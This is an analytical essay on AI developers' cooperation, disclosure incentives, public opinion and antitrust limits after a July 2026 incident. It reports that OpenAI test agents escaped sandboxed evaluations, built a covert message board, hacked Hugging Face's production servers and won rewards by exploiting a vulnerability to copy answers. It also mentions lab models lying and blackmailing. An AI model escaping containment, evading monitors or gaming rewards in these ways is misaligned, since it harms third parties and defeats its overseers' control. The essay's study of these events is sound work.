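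This is one of the few recorded steps that resemble conditional cooperation, and it is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend to counter secret racing. How much it helps will depend on whether rivals, as well as the company's own managers, learn what the evaluators find.

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It adds a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. It also promises outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

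### How much money and staff developers have pooled

Developers already had a joint organisation before the July 2026 incident. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to advance safety research, develop technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. That October, the four companies and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million, the AI Safety Fund, for independent researchers. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

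Developers had already shared information, tested each other's systems and pooled a little money. The fund's initial $10 million is in the same range as the estimated computing cost of OpenAI's investigation into a single incident, and about 1% of what four oil companies pledged after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

Since July, no developer appears to have publicly committed a specific new sum to a common safety fund or a specific number of staff to a joint team. OpenAI moved employees to security, safety and alignment work, but they still work for OpenAI. The members of Nvidia's alliance may put a lot of engineering time into shared tools, though the launch announcement describes what they will build without specifying what each will contribute.

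The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could change this. Hassabis originally proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis wrote that the AI version would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire technical experts and pay for large-scale testing. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

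That single organisation would cover shared testing, pooled money and agreed restraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now planning a more modest one. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undecided, so it could end up as weak as early Responsible Care.

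News reports differ on how far the plan has got. In July, Hassabis hoped that the body would be running by the end of the year. In mid-September, OpenAI said only that the three companies were working on the idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It seems not to have launched by 4 December. If it opened in early 2027, it would still have started a little faster than INPO, which took nine months.

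Six companies have accepted earlier deadlines in a separate agreement with the White House. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point plan that calls for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies made these commitments together, but each will presumably pay for its own auditor. The agreement could still make cooperation easier, because each company has some reason to expect the others to spend too.

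### Proposals for agreed restraint

In the weeks after the incident, "pacing" became the industry's preferred word for slowing down. The public letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for coordination between countries. Forlini describes its signatories as leading safety experts, while Axios says all the frontier companies signed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace.

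Amodei's essay was more specific. He called for the leading developers to agree, with help from democratic governments, on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He then listed possible agreements with rival states from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

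Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" could make AI much safer while giving up little strategic advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example supports part of this, but in their example, even a small loss from being the only firm to slow down keeps both firms racing. Amodei's argument therefore depends on other companies slowing down too, and none of the companies that praised the essay agreed to a specific limit.

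On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

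The objection is serious because a developer might keep its perplexity within an agreed limit while making its models more capable through other kinds of training. Neither side could then be sure that the other was keeping to the agreement. But this exchange went further than the earlier speeches, because a rival answered a proposal with data and a technical criticism.

On the same day, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch another joint text, the Dumfries House Principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, developers and deployers of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape regulation and do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

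### Did the incident cause the response?

The incident cannot have prompted the proposal for a standards body, because Hassabis published it on 14 July, before the attack was public. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI worked out its role on 20 July and announced it the next day.

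Hassabis had also been preparing his plan for months. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had sought comments from virtually every major AI company beforehand. Altman and Musk had praised the plan by 20 July. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), published on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis already wanted the United States to set terms for a body with international reach. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), published on the day OpenAI disclosed its role, described support for Hassabis's plan as growing.

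A jump in capability better explains the timing of that proposal. Hassabis decided to publish it because of concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". Developers may therefore take a warning seriously without an accident, based on evidence of what a model could do. Astra had a similar effect inside OpenAI a few weeks later.

Political pressure on developers had also been growing before the incident. In June, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis calls the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A predictable testing body would protect developers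 from such orders, so they already had a commercial reason to support one before the break-in. The government could block their sales, and rival oil companies had organised quickly under a similar threat after Macondo.

By mid-September, Donald Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax", which should have weakened this motive, but the three companies kept planning a standards body. The failure of the draft White House order helps explain why they chose a private organisation, but not why they wanted a standards body at all.

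Some of the September statements may have been prompted more by a resignation than by the July incident. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the week before 15 September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and ABC News links the sudden agreement among industry leaders to Coxon's resignation.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in talks for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks probably began in August, after the break-in became public and before Coxon resigned. Given this timing, the incident could have prompted them, but so could the Astra finding or the discussions that Hassabis had already started.

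Staff and investors gave the companies further private reasons for caution. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. A second break-in could frighten investors, but a long pause could reduce revenue, so the planned share sales could either encourage or discourage caution. OpenAI said that it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued. Delaying a share sale is stronger evidence of commitment than a speech, although the company may have had other reasons to wait.

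The evidence suggests that the incident caused only some of what AI developers did afterwards. It very probably caused OpenAI's controls of late July and the METR and Redwood analysis, and it prompted Nvidia to launch its alliance when it did. It was one of at least two causes of the August pause. It may have sped up work on a standards body, but that proposal was already public, had the support of rival companies and would have had a good chance of going ahead without the incident. Too much else happened between July and September to give the incident much of the credit for the statements about pacing.

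### Earlier incidents and cooperation without one

Earlier AI incidents mostly led to fixes by the company whose product was involved. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users and declaring its love for them in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection. The attacks on nine Mexican government agencies did more visible damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they do not seem to have led developers to create a joint fund or organisation either.

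The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's best-known joint organisation, by contrast came from government pressure and general concern about new models, not from a major accident. Its founders announced it five days after the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including a promise to set up or join such a forum.

The July incident differed from most earlier ones in two ways. Nobody directed the models to attack, so OpenAI could not blame a malicious user, and the main victim was another AI company. Both differences make it easier for a rival to imagine the same thing happening to itself. According to Axios, every major AI laboratory had also recently reported cyber incidents. Similar incidents at several companies are harder to dismiss as one developer's carelessness, but they also make it harder to tell how much any one incident changed what developers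 did.

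## Whether an incident is read as a warning

An AI incident can change developers' beliefs about danger only if they see it as evidence of danger, which they may not do at first. OpenAI treated the security problem it found in early July 2026 much like an ordinary bug, and used the term "warning shot" only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

How much people should learn from an incident depends on how much more likely the incident would be if AI were very dangerous than if it were not. Someone who expects any skilled hacking model to misbehave once its safeguards are off will learn little from seeing one do so. People's starting beliefs matter too. In a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion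 of damage. The same 2.5-fold increase in the odds would take someone who started at 10% to about 22%. That person and the sceptics would still disagree about whether to slow down, even though they agreed about what the incidents showed.

### Warnings and patched bugs

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are making a circular claim, because an event counts as a warning shot for them only if it convinces them.

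Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw its behavior as an attempt to manipulate humans, but Mikhail Parakhin, then a Microsoft executive, treated it as a bug to patch, and many users found it funny. Gwern expects this to be typical, because an AI system too weak to do harm will look clumsy when it tries. Adults can safely laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI models.

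A near miss can be read in the same two ways. An organisation that treats it as reassurance can get used to a fault because the fault has not yet caused an accident, which safety researchers call normalisation of deviance. If a disaster follows, investigators then find many earlier warnings.

Gwern's definition is narrower than the one used here because it covers only events in which nothing bad happened. The July incident had victims, which makes it harder to dismiss. A company can also avoid this circularity by deciding in advance what would change its mind. OpenAI already had a rule about pausing at a "Critical" level of hacking ability, so its staff did not have to start by debating what the finding about Astra meant. But such a rule works only if the company keeps it, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own.

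### Why people might draw the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a warning will be clear enough to help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that models had already cheated on tests, lied and tried to blackmail people in laboratory settings, and that this drew little reaction. Each case was easy to dismiss as contrived or rare, and each made the next one less newsworthy.

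They also argue that a clear disaster that people survived would probably come from a system weaker than a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans). A superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt and then let people shut it down. Developers could then blame the disaster on the system's weakness or on its users. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

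Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19, arguing that the mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have been enough to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. That research largely continued. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States toppled the Iraqi government because some officials already wanted to, even though that government had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock mainly helps people who have a plan ready, and that those who want to stop superintelligence should prepare now.

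Campaigners for a pause in AI development make a related argument, that the public must already understand the danger to recognise it in an incident. If an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment let thousands of patients die, hospitals would report the deaths separately and might blame power cuts or faulty software updates. By the time investigators identified the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some might turn the discussion to end-of-life care. On this view, it is both callous and unrealistic for activists to hope that a small disaster will persuade the public.

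OpenAI accepted responsibility for the July incident within days, so if people failed to take it as a warning, uncertainty about the cause can't be the main reason.

### Why a visible failure might still help

Others expect incidents to matter because governments and companies usually react to problems instead of anticipating them. An incident lets advocates of strict rules justify costly action by pointing to a failure that has already occurred instead of a danger that nobody has seen, which may persuade people who distrust theoretical arguments. Dario Amodei once similarly wrote that much stronger regulation might be needed, but that it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write useful rules.

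An incident can provide that detail as well as cause alarm. Aircraft investigators learn things from crashes that they could not have learned in a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only when engineers understand the machine. NASA could trace the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to probable causes such as worn wiring, whereas AI developers typically retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. The July incident falls between these cases, because investigators could reconstruct how the models got out, but that does not explain what inside the models made them so persistent.

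By September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and Donald Trump had rejected the idea, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The incident may have helped to get politicians discussing such costly measures. But Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that Congress had still not agreed on any limits by early October, and that the accord six companies had signed with the White House contained no stated penalty for breaking it.

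### Opposite lessons from the July incident

The first reactions came within two days of OpenAI's announcement. The table lists five, from AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) and Gold's CNN report, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*.

| Who | Lesson drawn | What it would ask of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Do not make models smarter, which probably requires global collaboration | Agreed restraint |
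| Greg Casar, Democratic congressman | Require independent testing and disclosure of incidents | Shared information, under legal compulsion |
| Zahra Timsah, head of an AI governance company | Test and contain systems thoroughly before release | Their own safety spending |
| Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Give all defenders more powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones | Shared tools, but no restraint |
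| Nikesh Arora, head of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks | Businesses must keep testing and improving their security | Nothing directly, since their customers would pay |

All five took the incident seriously. Soares and Delangue agreed that no company could deal with the problem alone, but Soares wanted developers to stop making models more capable, while Delangue wanted more people to have access to more capable models. Safety restrictions on American models had hindered Hugging Face's own investigation, which gave Delangue a practical reason for his view. If developers set up a joint fund, people who agreed with Soares would want to spend it on different things from people who agreed with Delangue, and Soares would see some of what Delangue wanted as an additional danger.

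Most of these lessons also suited the person or company that drew them. Soares had been calling for a halt for years, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Palo Alto Networks sells security. The lessons may still be right, but the pattern fits Gwern's argument that people had already reached their conclusions before an incident.

Other experts saw less cause for alarm. AP describes a view that such episodes are part of the trial and error of improving hacking ability. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the abilities that let a model attack also let it analyse threats and build defences. Some critics were not very surprised by the outcome, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. This explains why the models tried to hack something, but it explains less convincingly why they attacked a real company, because OpenAI had meant to keep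 them isolated.

Thickstun also raised the suspicion that OpenAI's alarm was good publicity. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to take warnings that its models are dangerous as a sign that they are powerful. This is a good reason to discount OpenAI's choice of words, but it casts little doubt on the event itself, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

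### Surveys before and after July 2026

Several polls in autumn 2026 found high concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI. Such a figure can't show the effect of the incident without an earlier answer to the same question. Concern was already high in October 2025, when 53% of 1,770 adults told the polling firm YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

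The best comparison comes from two Reuters/Ipsos polls. In the six days to 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, which Reuters describes as roughly the same share as in August 2025. The later poll surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. The earlier one surveyed 4,446 adults, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

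The table shows this alongside other questions that pollsters asked both before and after the incident. The additional figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (voters, Reuters) | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
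| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (voters, Reuters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (liberals, YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (conservatives, YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |
| Angry about AI (all adults, Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

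The belief closest to the subject of the incident, that AI could get out of control, did not change. However, the question was only about whether this *could* happen, so someone who already thought so in 2025 could have become much more worried without changing their answer.

The gaps between polls are long enough that other events could have caused the increases in the table. Opinion of AI was already worsening well before July. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Birnbaum also mentions reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and these reports could explain the greater opposition to AI targeting.

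Over a shorter period, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the incident either, because both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure and the September poll also followed a widely reported resignation at Anthropic. The rise could also be chance, since a single poll has a margin of error of 3 points.

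The public also did not become visibly more likely to think that AI was moving too fast. In October, 64% said so in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), compared with 66% in an earlier survey described in Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison is rough because different firms asked the question.

A better test may still be possible if the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeats its survey on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, which ended two days before OpenAI's announcement. The center had asked many of the same questions in February and March. Another round would show whether opinion changed faster after the incident than before it.

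Even a rise in concern might not put much pressure on developers. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few weeks before the incident, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Telling people about the incident

No published survey experiment appears to have randomly assigned some respondents to read about the July incident. The nearest substitute is a set of focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants used a dial to register their reactions while listening to a scripted argument for AI safety rules. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

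In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

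This is weak evidence of the size of any effect, because Engagious published no scores for the two scripts and changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by acknowledging in the new version that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The firm was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules.

Still, the focus groups suggest why national opinion may have changed so little. If most people never heard of the incident, it could not have changed their views, however persuasive it was to those who did. By contrast, 69% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The focus groups also partly support the campaigners' view that people need an explanation, since participants heard the story as part of an argument about what it meant. But participants needed only a few minutes of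 explanation, not years of public education.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so they did not need to become more worried to support regulation.

### What developers' own staff think

The public's views affect developers indirectly, through customers and politicians. Staff and managers decide what a company spends on safety, and they have better information than the public. Most of them presumably heard about the July incident at once, so lack of awareness cannot explain a weak response from them.

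Two AI researchers gave public warnings in September. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reports.

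It is unclear whether the July incident changed either of their minds. Both spoke about seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and safety researchers such as Hubinger often held similar views long before it. People who resign or speak out are also probably not typical of their colleagues. Coxon's case is slightly more informative than a safety specialist's would be, because pretraining staff build the models' capabilities and have less professional reason to focus on the risks.

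No developer appears to have surveyed its staff about the danger both before and after July and published the results. An anonymous poll repeated at several companies would be more useful than any of the national polls, particularly if it also covered what employees expected rival companies to do. A researcher who is convinced that the incident was a warning may still see no point in slowing down if they think staff at other companies have treated it as a bug.

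## How commercial interest, secrecy and antitrust law change the response

Developers can learn from a rival's incident only if they hear about it in time. OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face but did not describe them publicly until August.

### Signals that OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were reaching the internet from tests meant to keep them offline. The agents had also turned a tool for storing software into an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later, agents were running their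 own code on Hugging Face's production servers, 41 of them in all. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

This looks more like misjudgement than concealment, because staff who saw no serious problem had nothing to announce. Either way, rivals had no particular reason to check their own tests for similar gaps, and they could not learn that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a program, used a vulnerability to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Any developer that trains agents by reinforcement learning could mistakenly reward the same kind of behaviour.

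A company that does recognise an incident still has reasons to keep quiet. An announcement can bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, who learn what to fix without any loss of their own. Suppose a company would lose 10 by disclosing an incident, and 40 if it hid the incident and outsiders found out. If it considers only its own interests, it will disclose only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%.

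In July, outsiders were likely to hear of the incident because the victim was another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might have heard nothing. But a disclosure has limited value if the source is unknown. Three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents took control of a machine at OpenAI through a recently published Linux flaw, then gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems.

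OpenAI's announcement on 21 July may have made further disclosures easier. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed its own accidental break-ins at three companies, which followed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems. Both companies may have searched their records because of OpenAI's case, or they may have expected less blame for a later admission than for the first.

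### Who has to report an incident

The law forces some disclosures, but the main duties fit the July incident badly.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must report | Weakness in a case like July's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | In force | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Applies only to models on the market |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's emergency office, within 15 days | Mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm |
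| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Safety incidents involving frontier models | Not yet law |
| Secure AI Development Act | Bill in Congress | Nothing compulsory, since it would create a voluntary reporting system | Companies could stay silent |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. OpenAI says the main driver of the July intrusion was an internal research model that it never put on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty may therefore not apply to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty could cover some of the incident if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. This gap matters because developers have their most capable models in-house before anyone can buy them, and often run dangerous tests during that time.

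New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced state rules on incident reporting with federal ones. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting, but that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to it by 1 December.

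A developer's report to a government office helps its rivals only if the office shares what it learns, and California exempts these reports from its public records law. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face wants developers to be required to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. This would give far more information to rivals, but also to attackers. The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center is a more limited option. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes it as a way for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to exchange information about security threats.

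### Whether legal action discourages disclosure

Companies that disclose an incident may face legal consequences. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

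In the example above, if lawsuits raised the cost of disclosure from 10 to 20, a company would come forward only when it thought the chance of discovery was above 50%. If the cost of a failed cover-up also doubled, from 40 to 80, the threshold would return to 25%. So legal action discourages disclosure mainly when companies that come forward fare no better than companies that hide what happened. American aviation regulators address this by promising not to use shared safety data to punish airlines.

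There is little evidence so far that legal pressure deters developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its detailed technical report in the same week as Alabama's subpoena, so this amount of pressure did not stop it from disclosing. But the public already knew about the break-in, and silence would have looked bad. A better test would be whether developers still volunteer incidents that no outsider has noticed, but outsiders cannot count those kept secret.

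### Whether rivals lose or gain

An incident gives rivals a commercial reason to cooperate if it damages the whole industry, but if it mainly sends customers to them, they may prefer to let the company responsible struggle. An incident can do both. For example, a developer with 30% of a market worth 100 has sales of 30. If an incident at a competitor shrinks the market to 90, the developer's sales fall to 27. But if it also takes five points of market share from the competitor, its sales rise to 31.5. Its sales end up higher than before the incident if it gains more than about 3.3 points.

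No developer appears to have published figures on customers it won or lost because of the July incident, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the damage clearly affected the whole industry. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a series of bills, introduced particularly after the break-in, that would bind other developers as well as OpenAI. One would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down. Another, the Stop Rogue AI Act, calls for federal guidelines on tracking and controlling agents, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced it.

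Rivals also had a chance to gain, because OpenAI delayed Astra while Anthropic carried on. Anthropic's own disclosure, nine days after OpenAI's, probably weakened any claim it had to be the safer supplier. Small investors do not seem to have turned against either company. In mid-September, posts on the investor site Stocktwits were "bullish" about OpenAI and "extremely bullish" about Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site. These posts are weak evidence of how business customers reacted, and those customers give developers a more direct commercial reason for caution.

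If developers share the political damage from an incident but not the commercial damage, they have more reason to agree on standards that might satisfy lawmakers than to pay for one another's safety work. Their actions after July are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, objected that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead, because they would be setting the rules and standards for the rest of the market, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that the leaders were asking for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

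Which of them is right depends on how the rules treat smaller companies. Lawmakers can address Gomez's concern by putting most of the burden on the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and companies that just use other developers' AI would have the lightest duties. Smaller developers could also benefit from clearer permission to share information, since none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and they can least afford long legal reviews.

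This reply doesn't address Gomez's point about who writes the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves. If they chose tests that were cheap for a company with thousands of engineers and expensive for everyone else, the rules could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Giving smaller developers and outside experts votes would reduce that risk.

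### Pressure from investors and from China

Asianet Newsable reports that the debate over a slowdown worried investors about future spending on chips and data centres. This could make restraint more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both plan to sell shares, though OpenAI is under less pressure because it has decided to wait until after 2026. No published evidence shows that a planned share sale changed a particular safety decision at either company.

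Competition with China has had a more visible effect. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. This is a serious concern because the lead is now small. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones but are now only 4 to 6 months ahead. A three-month pause by American developers alone would use up between half and three quarters of that lead, while OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used up about a tenth.

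This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would continue at full speed during a pause, but they might slow down because some of their progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that American companies could delay Chinese progress by giving new models only to trusted partners at first. This would work only if they all did so, since access to any one comparable model could be enough for distillation. Fear of China is therefore a stronger argument against pausing development than against delaying releases.

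### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning regardless of any justification. The classic example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, and Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement among AI labs to pause development looks much like one.

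The table orders types of cooperation roughly from the safest in American law to the riskiest.

| Type of cooperation | Legal position | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes findings or pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement | OpenAI did both in 2026 |
| Rivals share information about cyberattacks | A 2015 law protects it | Common in other industries |
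| Rivals run common tests on released models | Apparently acceptable to the companies' lawyers | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Rivals share information about unreleased models or distillation | Uncertain | Forum members have discussed how to detect distillation, but not how to counter it |
| Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when told | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky | Only a proposal |
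| Rivals agree with one another to slow down | May be illegal *per se* | Only a proposal |

A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In a case Felstead discusses, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to developers trying to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers must still consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

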